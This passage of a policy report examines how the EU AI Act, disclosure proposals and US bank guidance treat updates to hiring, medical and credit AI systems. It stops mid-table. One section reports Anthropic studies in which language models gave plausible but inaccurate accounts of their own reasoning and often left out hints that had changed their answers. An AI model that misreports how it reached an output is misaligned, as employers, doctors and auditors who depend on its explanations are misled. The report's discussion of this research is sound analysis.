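The Act does not say how large an effect on compliance must be to make an updated system new, or whether an improvement counts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), traces the concept of substantial modification to EU product law. Under the official guide to that law, the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. On this reading, a hiring model that only became more accurate would not need a new assessment. China, by contrast, requires a review when new data significantly improve a medical model. When a new assessment is needed, the EU guide allows a company to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

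Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all CERRE members with an interest in these rules, were among those that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. The paper attributes its views solely to its author, Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems.

Article 43(4) also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. In principle, this permits online learning, which EASA rejects. The rule resembles the American change control plan, except that a maker of hiring software has no regulator to approve its plan.

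Nobody can list in advance the parameters that a model will learn from its users, but the provider can set limits on the result. For a hiring model that learns from recruiters' choices, the provider could specify a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference between groups of applicants, and have the software stop learning when the model reaches either limit. CERRE notes that changes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could create new risks, so they would not be covered merely because the provider had planned for some learning.

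A learning system can also distort the data it later learns from. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops of this kind. Suppose a hiring model underrates people who have taken a career break. Of 200 such applicants, 60 would do the job well, but the model shortlists only 10 and the employer hires 2. If the model then learns from the people hired, the new training data will include at most 2 successes from this group instead of 60, and the model may rank similar applicants even lower the next year. The provider could weaken this loop by asking employers to interview a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores.

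A change that the provider planned does not need a new assessment, but the changed system must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to control feedback loops.

### Changes to a hiring system

In CERRE's first example, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, the purpose the vendor assessed it for. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. Unless the vendor anticipated these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

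Four variants contain only one change each, and CERRE leaves their outcomes open:

| Change | Who makes it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned it, and whether results shift between groups |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, through the vendor's settings | Whether the vendor assessed those settings |
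| Use for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | How narrowly the vendor defined the purpose |
| A newer general-purpose model underneath | Vendor | Whether the vendor planned the replacement and set limits on its effects |

Retraining on the same kind of data does not change the system's purpose. If the vendor planned for the retraining and the new version stays within the vendor's limits, no new assessment is necessary. If the vendor did not plan for it, the retailer has to check whether the retraining affects compliance, and it cannot do this from overall accuracy alone. Suppose the old version shortlisted 30% of qualified applicants both under and over the age of 50, and the retrained version shortlists 32% of the younger group and 24% of the older one. Overall accuracy might be unchanged, but the shift could affect compliance because the requirements also cover bias. A retailer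 that never compares the groups could become a provider without realising it.

The scoring weights are different because the vendor built the settings and must have expected customers to use them, but it may not have assessed every possible weight. If the vendor tested weights for work experience from 20% to 60%, a retailer that chose 90% would have a system that nobody had assessed, even though no code or training data had changed. The vendor can prevent this by limiting each weight to the range it tested, much as the maker of the X-ray program could limit each hospital's alert threshold.

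If the vendor's instructions mention only entry-level shop jobs, using the software to rank candidates for finance director is arguably a new purpose, even though the retailer is still recruiting. The definition of intended purpose, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces, includes the "specific context and conditions of use" stated by the provider. The retailer could reply that Article 3(23) concerns "a change to an AI system" and that it has not changed the software. On that reading, it might have broken the separate duty to follow the vendor's instructions without becoming a provider. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on purposes that expand within one listed use. Treating the use for every job as a new purpose is safer for applicants because it leads to an assessment of the software for the jobs they want.

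A vendor that replaces the underlying model remains the provider, so only the first three questions are open. CERRE assumes that the new model significantly affects predictive accuracy. Unless the vendor planned for the change, it would probably be a substantial modification. Article 43(4)'s rule for learning systems seems a poor fit because the software has not learned anything in use, so the vendor would have to rely on the more general exemption for planned changes in Article 3(23).

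The vendor also has to know that the model has changed. If the model's developer releases new versions under the same name, as DeepSeek did, the vendor might supply a different hiring system from one month to the next without deciding to.

A provider may want to test the new model on some real applicants first, but the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product goes on sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions. CERRE warns that an A/B test inside an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. Article 60 allows supervised real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a registered test plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

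### A permitted update that makes other systems worse

CERRE's hospital example involves four systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward and makes its alarms more sensitive for those System A classed as high-risk. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, using System C's estimate of whether a patient will get worse.

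System A's vendor retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. This could still do harm. To use invented figures, suppose System A used to estimate a 20% risk of serious complications for each of 100 elderly patients. The new version estimates 10%, which is accurate because 10 of them will have complications. System C treats only patients above 15% as high-risk, so all 100 now get its less sensitive alarms. These give timely warning for only 6 of the 10 patients who have complications, whereas the more sensitive alarms would have done so for 9. System D may then recommend moving some of the other four out of intensive care too early.

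Under the four questions, none of the systems needs a new assessment. System A's vendor planned its update, and nobody changed the other three. The scores that Systems B and C receive no longer mean what they did when those systems were validated, and for System C the update has the same effect as drift. But Article 3(23) covers changes to a system, and a change in its inputs does not clearly count as one.

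One solution would be to treat the four systems as one. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, published in May 2026, take this approach when linked systems have a combined purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. If the same principle applied to modifications, the update to System A would change the combined system, which nobody had assessed. The hospital might then count as the provider of the combined system because it had connected the parts, even though it neither wrote the software nor released the update. The draft concerns classification, so it does not settle whether modifications would be treated this way.

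Contracts could help, since Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the AI systems and components it uses. System C's vendor might therefore need an agreement with System A's vendor if it designed System C to use that score. If the hospital connected the two systems itself, the vendors may never have dealt with each other. CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should tell one another about modifications.

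Post-market monitoring might eventually reveal the missed warnings, but three additional cases among 100 patients would be hard to distinguish from chance. The hospital could find the problem sooner if, before accepting the update, it ran Systems B and C on past patients' records with both the old and the new scores. System A's vendor would need to give notice of the update and let the hospital keep the old version during the test.

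### The incentive to foresee everything

Since a planned change needs no new assessment, a vendor has a reason to plan for as many changes as possible. The hiring vendor could declare that it may retrain the model, alter the weights and replace the underlying model whenever this improves the product, for any kind of job. It would avoid later assessments, and its software would be easier to sell because customers would be less likely to become providers by accident.

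A broad assessment also places more demands on the vendor. A vendor that includes every kind of job has to show that the software works for all of them, and it remains responsible when customers make changes that it planned for. CERRE points out that the breadth of the first assessment determines how reassessment work is divided between companies. A vendor that wanted to avoid responsibility could choose a narrow assessment, so that customers became the providers of whatever they altered.

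The drawbacks of a broad plan deter a vendor only if it expects someone to check its claims. For many medical devices, an outside body can do this before they go on sale. For hiring software, the first independent check may come years after sale, when the national market surveillance authority that enforces the Act asks for the documentation. If the authority decided that a vague plan had never covered an update, the vendor would have been selling the updated system without a valid assessment.

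The wording of Article 43(4) is another restraint, because the provider must determine in advance how both the system and its performance will change. A plan to "retrain when useful" does not specify performance. A plan could set a performance limit by requiring the vendor to retrain each January and release the new version only if shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women differ by no more than 2 percentage points. An inspector could then check whether the vendor had complied. The Commission could make such limits a condition of the exemption.

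Small losses can still add up over several updates, as they did for the brain tumour model. To deal with this, CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic reassessment of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra burden on companies.

The reviewer would have to compare the current version with the one first assessed, not with the previous one. A yearly review might also come too late if the vendor releases an update every month. Checking the total change against a fixed limit at each release would catch a decline earlier, and would take little work once the vendor had set up the test. More broadly, CERRE recommends that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification. This would suit the companies that supported the work, but it is also reasonable for safety, because a vendor that faces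 a full assessment for every correction may leave faults in place. The recommendation is much safer if the total change is limited.

### Why the test fits general-purpose systems badly

A general-purpose system, such as an office assistant based on a large language model, usually has no first conformity assessment, because its provider does not sell it for a high-risk use. The first question therefore has no answer, since there was no assessment in which the provider could have foreseen the update. The intended purpose also gives little help in deciding whether an update makes a new system when the provider offers the system for almost any task.

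Here the Act relies on a different rule, Article 25(1)(c), under which anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This rule works well for a company that builds a recruiting tool on top of a language model. The company clearly gives the system a high-risk purpose when it writes instructions that make the model rank CVs, even though the model itself stays the same.

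The rule works less well when use changes gradually. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some later ask it to compare candidates systematically, but they still do the ranking themselves. Nobody decides to introduce a hiring system. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, report that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret recruitment broadly and include tools that score candidates even when a person makes the final decision. But classification depends on the intended use, and it is unclear whether the habits of a few employees establish that use. A company guide telling recruiters how to compare candidates with the assistant would be much stronger evidence of it.

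A university has a similar problem if lecturers use an AI assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of such tools into providers of high-risk systems. But with a high threshold, software could influence decisions about jobs and grades without anyone having assessed it for that use.

AI agents make the rule even harder to apply. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start comparing job candidates as one step in a larger task, such as staffing a new shop. No person has changed the agent's purpose, so Article 25(1)(c) does not clearly identify a provider. CERRE asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the company that made the agent and the one that uses it.

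The company that made the original system may have to help whoever becomes the new provider. In June 2026, CERRE described the extent of this duty as unsettled. Amendments published in the Official Journal of the European Union a month later partly clarified it. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. Authorities can fine the original provider for refusing.

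A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general-purpose systems have an obvious reason to do so, and the new provider might then have to assess a model it knows very little about. However, Simon and colleagues report that under the draft guidelines, such a ban does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category if the marketing or technical documents suggest a high-risk use.

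### New dates and missing guidelines

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

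Preparations are still behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

The rules for products may also change before they apply. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that certain duties under the Act can be limited. Articles 15 and 25 are among the articles that can be limited, so medical device law might partly replace the Act's rules on feedback loops and on who becomes the provider.

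The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the documents it planned to develop during 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft. Companies therefore have the definition in Article 3(23) but no official examples of which updates count as substantial modifications.

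Under the amendments, a vendor that sells the first copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type and model without an assessment under the Act until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but these older systems have no initial assessment under the Act to compare a change against.

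This gives vendors a reason not to update old models. Suppose a vendor notices in 2028 that its hiring model has drifted and now underrates older applicants. If it redesigns and retrains the model, it may have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If it does nothing, those requirements, including the duty to monitor performance, still do not apply, although the employer remains subject to discrimination law.

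## Records and explanations required by the EU AI Act

A provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk system on the market without the documents the AI Act requires, however well the system works. An update that the provider planned in advance does not need a new assessment, but the provider still has to document it. More duties begin once a hospital or an employer starts using the system. An inspector should be able to tell from these records whether the system is legal, but a doctor who relies on it may still not know why its advice has changed.

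### Evidence needed before a system is used

The main record is the technical documentation, which the provider writes before sale and then keeps up to date. It must enable authorities and any outside assessor to judge whether the system complies. Annex IV to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its data, signed test reports, the changes planned in advance and the changes made since. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, smaller companies may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing its product.

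A high-risk system must also have a logging capability before it is sold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and possible substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act specifies the minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not specify the contents in this detail for hiring software or medical devices.

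The provider must also write instructions for use. Under Article 13, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions include the system's accuracy, known risks and any changes the provider planned at the first assessment. The deployer therefore learns in advance that the provider may retrain the model, but not necessarily when or with what effect.

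Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer has to assign this oversight to competent people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often rely on an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and record what that person may decide, when they must intervene and whom they should contact if something goes wrong.

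### Duties that begin with use

Once the system is in use, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring. *Article 72* requires it to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could help with linked hospital systems like those in CERRE's example. *Recital 155* cites systems that continue to learn as a reason for monitoring. The provider must write the monitoring plan before sale, but the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for it.

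*Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, except critical infrastructure. It does not cover a medical device merely because the device is high-risk. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion arguing that the right may have little practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

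| Evidence | Who holds it | Who may see it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | National authorities and any outside assessor | 10 years after the system goes on sale |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider and deployer | Deployer's staff and authorities | 10 years for the provider's copy, as part of the technical documentation |
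| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider has the design; deployer has the staff assignments | Authorities | 10 years for the design; none stated for the assignments |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider or deployer, depending on who controls them | Authorities, on request | 6 months |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Authorities | 10 years for the plan; none stated for the data |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The person affected | None stated |

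The July 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties but not Articles 72 and 86. But they also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the two articles probably have little effect until those rules apply.

A rejected job applicant has no right to see the technical documentation, but a public body that enforces discrimination law can obtain it. Under the amended Article 77, such a body requests the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or the deployer if it does not already have them. The Commission's AI Office has additional powers over many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect the provider's premises, order access to the system and require the provider to keep data.

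The periods in the table suit a product that never changes better than one that changes often. Springlex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping*, an unofficial copy of the Act, shows that the ten years run from the date the system went on sale. Read literally, this would let a provider release a planned update in the ninth year and discard the documentation a year later.

Providers must keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. The AI Office has five years to fine a company for an infringement. It can order the company to keep its logs, but the company may already have deleted them.

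### The standards are late

European standards should turn these general duties into engineering requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The quality management standard has been published, but the logging standard is still a draft.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released its draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for formal comment in May 2026, more than 15 months behind schedule. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which would give companies six months before the first duties apply in December 2027. An international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is closer to completion. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft. The German standards institute's project page,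 *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

CEN's draft would extend the six-month minimum for keeping logs if a system could cause irreversible harm. The provider would have to make sure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability of an authority or provider to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A system could meet that definition even if its users did not know why its advice had changed.

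### When users cannot tell why an answer changed

Update opacity means that users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that this matters because people learn how far to trust a system by working with it. For instance, a doctor may have noticed that a program is reliable for young patients but too cautious at night. After an update, the doctor may still be relying on experience with the old version.

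The information the doctor needs may not exist, because nobody recorded what the update changed. It may be in a document the doctor has no time to find during an emergency. Or the doctor may have it but be unable to use it. For example, knowing that overnight retraining changed a neural network's weights would not help anyone decide whether to transfer a patient.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that neither the AI Act nor engineers' monitoring tools identify which changes to a system matter to a doctor. The Act's test is too coarse because it identifies changes that affect compliance or purpose. Monitoring tools can detect much smaller changes, but their reports are designed for engineers. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding which permitted changes to disclose.

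### Profiles, levels and a disclosure threshold

The rule starts from a trustworthiness profile, a list of the qualities that a system needs in a particular use, each with a way of measuring it. The profile may include accuracy, resistance to drift, security and how well human oversight works. At any time t, the measurements form a list of numbers:

m(t) = (m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t))

A second function, L, sorts each such list into one of a few trustworthiness levels, so the system's level at time t is T(t) = L(m(t)). In the paper's simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and the boundaries between three levels are at 0.68 and 0.9. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91, the system stays at the top level, but if it falls to 0.89, the system drops one level. A change of level calls for action, such as a rollback or a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer discrete levels to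 a continuous scale because small fluctuations near a boundary could otherwise lead to repeated reassessments.

The disclosure rule deals with updates that leave the level unchanged. It measures the distance Δ between the system's profile at deployment, t₀, and its profile after update i:

If Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update.

The threshold ε depends on the use, and a provider must set it low enough to trigger disclosure before the system drops a level. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of measurements. A provider could also give more weight to measurements that got worse than to those that improved.

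### A stroke program after eight months

Ferrario and Hatherley apply the rule to an imaginary program for emergency stroke care. The program uses brain scans, the patient's age, the time symptoms began and a stroke severity score to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring and re-evaluating them.

After the program has been used for eight months, new software on the hospital network's scanners changes the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves a little, and the program stays at the highest trustworthiness level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often.

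The paper gives no measurements for this case, so the figures below are invented. Suppose the top level requires an AUC of at least 0.90 and a false-positive rate of at most 0.15, and that the disclosure threshold is 0.10.

| Measurement | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.005 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Share of over-75s with moderate scores recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

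The distance is 0.135, so the provider must disclose the update even though the level has not changed. Without the last row, the distance would be 0.015 and the provider would not have to disclose it. The rule therefore works only if someone decided in advance to measure the behaviour that later changes.

Totals can also stay the same when individual recommendations change. Suppose both versions recommend transfer for 60 of 200 past patients, but the new version drops 12 patients from that group and adds 12 others. The transfer rate is still 30%, although 24 patients would get different advice. The provider could detect this by running both versions on the same stored cases and counting how many recommendations differ.

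Another weakness is that the rule always compares the system with the version first deployed. If the provider disclosed the stroke update and later rolled it back, the distance would return to zero and the rule would not require a notice. Doctors who had adjusted to the updated version would then be wrong again. It would be better to compare each update with the version users were last told about. This would cover the rollback and still detect a series of small changes once they added up to more than ε.

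### Lawful, logged and still unexplained

In the paper's example, a hospital doctor sends a stroke patient for monitoring four days after the update, and the patient gets worse. A review concludes that the patient should have gone to a specialist centre. The doctor did not know that the program's behaviour for elderly patients had changed.

The provider can show that the update stayed within the limits it had set in advance, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the program. The logs may contain the version and the recommendation, and the technical documentation may describe the retraining correctly. These records could satisfy the Act's duties on documentation and logging even if nobody warned the doctor about the update. A lawyer might argue that, contrary to Article 14, the doctor could not interpret the output properly, but the Act does not expressly require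 a notice to users when a permitted update takes effect.

The right to an explanation would not fill this gap, because it belongs to the patient, not the doctor. The patient may have a claim, since the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. But the hospital would have to explain the decision it made that night, not what an earlier version of the system would have recommended.

Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short notice in the program, with the date of the update and the words "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". One click would open a comparison. The hospital's risk managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get a full record. The provider would also need evidence that the hospital had received and acknowledged the notice.

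The suggested notice is probably too vague for a doctor with only minutes to decide, because it does not give the direction of the change. "Now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75" would take no longer to read. Even a clear notice might not have changed the outcome. The update made transfer recommendations more frequent for some elderly patients, but this patient was wrongly kept for monitoring, so the old version might have made the same mistake. Only comparing the two versions on this patient's data could show whether it would have.

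### Too many notices

One objection to disclosure is that doctors would soon ignore it. If a doctor uses five AI systems and each changes every two weeks, disclosing every change would produce 130 notices a year. If only four of those notices affected how the doctor should treat patients, the other 126 would make those four easier to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley accept this objection, so they propose a threshold and different levels of detail for different readers.

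If the provider sets the threshold for disclosure, it may prefer a high one, since notices about changed behaviour can worry customers and give lawyers evidence. Under the proposal, the provider must document each decision not to disclose, so that authorities can review it later. It would be safer if someone else, such as the outside body that assesses a medical device, checked the threshold before the first sale. Hospitals could help by marking which past notices had changed what their doctors did.

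Providers can also reduce the number of notices by making updates less disruptive. Hatherley recommends "update compatibility", which means constraining an update so that the system behaves as before where continuity matters. The stroke program's provider might reject any retrained version that changed the advice for more than 5% of past patients, unless the new advice was clearly better. This could mean giving up some accuracy, but an improvement that doctors misunderstand may not help patients much.

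### Explanations that sound right and are wrong

A more serious objection is that an explanation can be convincing and false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

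Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), measured how often such accounts leave out something important. The study added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both have since been replaced by newer models, whose rates may differ. But an employer that asks a language model why it ranked one candidate below another should not assume that the answer describes how the model produced the ranking.

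Programs that are not language models often rely on a separate method to produce reasons. One such method builds a simpler model that imitates the original and takes the reasons from the simpler model. Suppose the simpler model agrees with a hiring system on 950 of 1,000 applicants, but 40 of the 50 disagreements concern the 80 applicants who took a career break. Half of that group would then get reasons for a decision that the hiring system did not make. Even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons.

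Ferrario and Hatherley cite research on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result, and note that these can also stop being valid when the model changes. An employer might tell an applicant in March that one more year of experience would have put them on the shortlist. If the vendor retrains the model in June, the applicant could return a year later with that experience and still miss the shortlist.

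These problems are a reason to test explanations rather than abandon them. If the employer says that a lack of experience decided the result, an auditor can add a year of experience to the application and rerun it through the same version of the system. If the ranking hardly moves, the explanation was probably wrong. Article 86 requires clear and meaningful explanations but does not prescribe a test like this. The test is possible only if somebody has kept that version.

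Notices about updates can avoid much of the difficulty by reporting measured behaviour. Anyone with both versions of the stroke program and the same patients' data can check that transfer recommendations for a group of patients rose from 30% to 42%. It is much harder to verify that they rose because the model now gives more weight to one type of scan, and the doctor can be more careful with those patients without knowing the reason.

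### Reconstructing one output after three updates

Suppose a hospital installs version 1 of the stroke program in January 2029, and the provider releases versions 2, 3 and 4 in April, July and October. Four days after version 4 arrives, the program recommends monitoring a 78-year-old patient, who then deteriorates. The family complains in June 2030, two months after the six-month minimum for keeping the logs ended.

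If the evidence still exists, the auditor can run the patient's data through all four versions. Perhaps versions 1 and 2 recommend transfer while versions 3 and 4 recommend monitoring. The July update would then have changed the advice, although the October one looked more suspicious. If all four recommend monitoring, none of the updates is to blame. To find out, and to establish who knew about the change, the auditor would need the following records:

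1. The log entry for the recommendation, with the time, the exact version and what appeared on the doctor's screen. The Act requires logs but does not specify these details for a stroke program.
2. The scans and other patient data in the form in which the model received them, and the version of the scanner's software.
3. Working copies of all four versions, including their parameters, decision thresholds and supporting software. Annex IV requires a description of changes to the system, but does not expressly require a saved copy of each model.
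4. The training data for each version, or fingerprints that show which data the provider used, and the reason for each update.
5. The test results for each version, with separate figures for patients over 75, and the limits that the provider set before testing.
6. The name of the person who approved each release, and the grounds for treating it as a planned change.
7. The date and time when each version reached this hospital, which may be later than its release.
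8. The measured distance between versions, the disclosure threshold and any notice to the hospital, with proof of who received it. The Act does not expressly require these records.
9. The instructions for use in force that night, and the name and training of the person responsible for oversight.
10. The doctor's own notes, showing whether they followed the recommendation and what other information they had.
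11. The monitoring data and complaints from before the October update, which could show whether the provider already knew of a problem.
12. Any explanation that the hospital gave the family, and the result of testing it against version 4.

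## Validation and reasons for refusal in bank lending

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Bank supervisors have published guidance since 2011 on how banks should check their models. Neither the law nor the guidance requires a bank to get a regulator's approval before releasing a retrained model. The bank approves its own updates, but examiners can inspect its work and applicants it refuses can ask for the reasons.

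### Guidance on models since 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance led banks to invest heavily in regular validation and documentation, and supervisors applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

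On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and most American banks are much smaller. The guidance is not enforceable even for large banks, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or lend unsafely.

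SR 26-2 covers statistical models and most machine learning, but a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies to a scoring model trained on repayment records, but a bank that uses a language model to assess applications must work out its own controls. The agencies said they would ask the public for information about the excluded systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

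The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is a recent executive order's term for AI. The framework mainly addresses generative AI and agents, including their use in credit decisions. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no enforceable requirements either, and much of it lists things a bank "may" do. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

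### How a bank validates a model

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into a review of the model's design, a comparison of its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring while the model is in use.

The design review covers the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' tests. If a model is too complex for reviewers to follow its theory, they can measure which inputs most affect its output or compare it with another model.

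Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with real outcomes. Suppose a bank approves 5,000 loans using version 2 of its scoring model, which predicts that 4% of the borrowers, or 200 people, will default. If 290 default, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. But if defaults take a year to appear and the bank retrains the model every three months, it will be using version 6 by the time it can judge version 2.

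Outcomes analysis also misses applicants the model wrongly refuses, because they never get a loan to repay. Version 2 could refuse 300 reliable borrowers and still have a very low default rate. The bank could find such errors by making small loans to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, or by checking how refused applicants later repaid other lenders.

Monitoring looks for drift as customers, products or the economy change, and it can give a warning before any borrower defaults.

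The guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. It does not require a separate department, and the standard for a validation is its rigour rather than the bank's reporting structure. This spares a small team some bureaucracy but makes independence harder for an examiner to verify. A bank that buys its model should still validate it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

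A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validation with extra controls, such as a low limit on the size of each loan.

### The model inventory and combined effects

Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing. SR 26-2 calls for the inventory to hold enough information to understand the risks, but does not prescribe what to record. For a model that changes, a useful entry would give the current version, purpose, owner and known limits, and the date and result of the last validation.

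An inventory also lets the bank see which models share data or assumptions and assess their combined risk. Suppose an applicant must pass both a credit model and a fraud model. Each passes 90% of people with long credit records and 80% of people with short ones, and the bank tolerates a gap of 12 percentage points in any one model. If the two models' errors are independent, 81% of the first group pass both but only 64% of the second, a gap of 17 points even though each model is within the limit.

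A different kind of check can miss a gap even in a single model, as de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, show. In their example, two groups are equally creditworthy, but the lender knows less about one of them and lowers its scores to be cautious:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets how heavily the lender penalises uncertainty. In an invented example, estimates for people with long records and for people with short ones follow the same bell curve, with an average of 650 and a standard deviation of 50, and the cut-off is 620. If the penalty is 10 points for long records and 40 for short ones, the bank accepts about 66% of the first group and 42% of the second. A validator who checks only that equal scores lead to equal decisions will find no fault.

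Researchers at the Santander bank's AI laboratory propose monitoring results across all the systems involved in a decision. They tested parts of the idea in simulations, not in a working bank. But a bank can compare acceptance rates at the end of its own process without adopting their full design.

### When a new version needs a new validation

SR 26-2 contains no list of changes that require a new validation. The timing depends partly on how often the model changes and by how much, so each bank has to write its own rule. A sensible one might look like this:

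| Change | Check before release |
|---|---|
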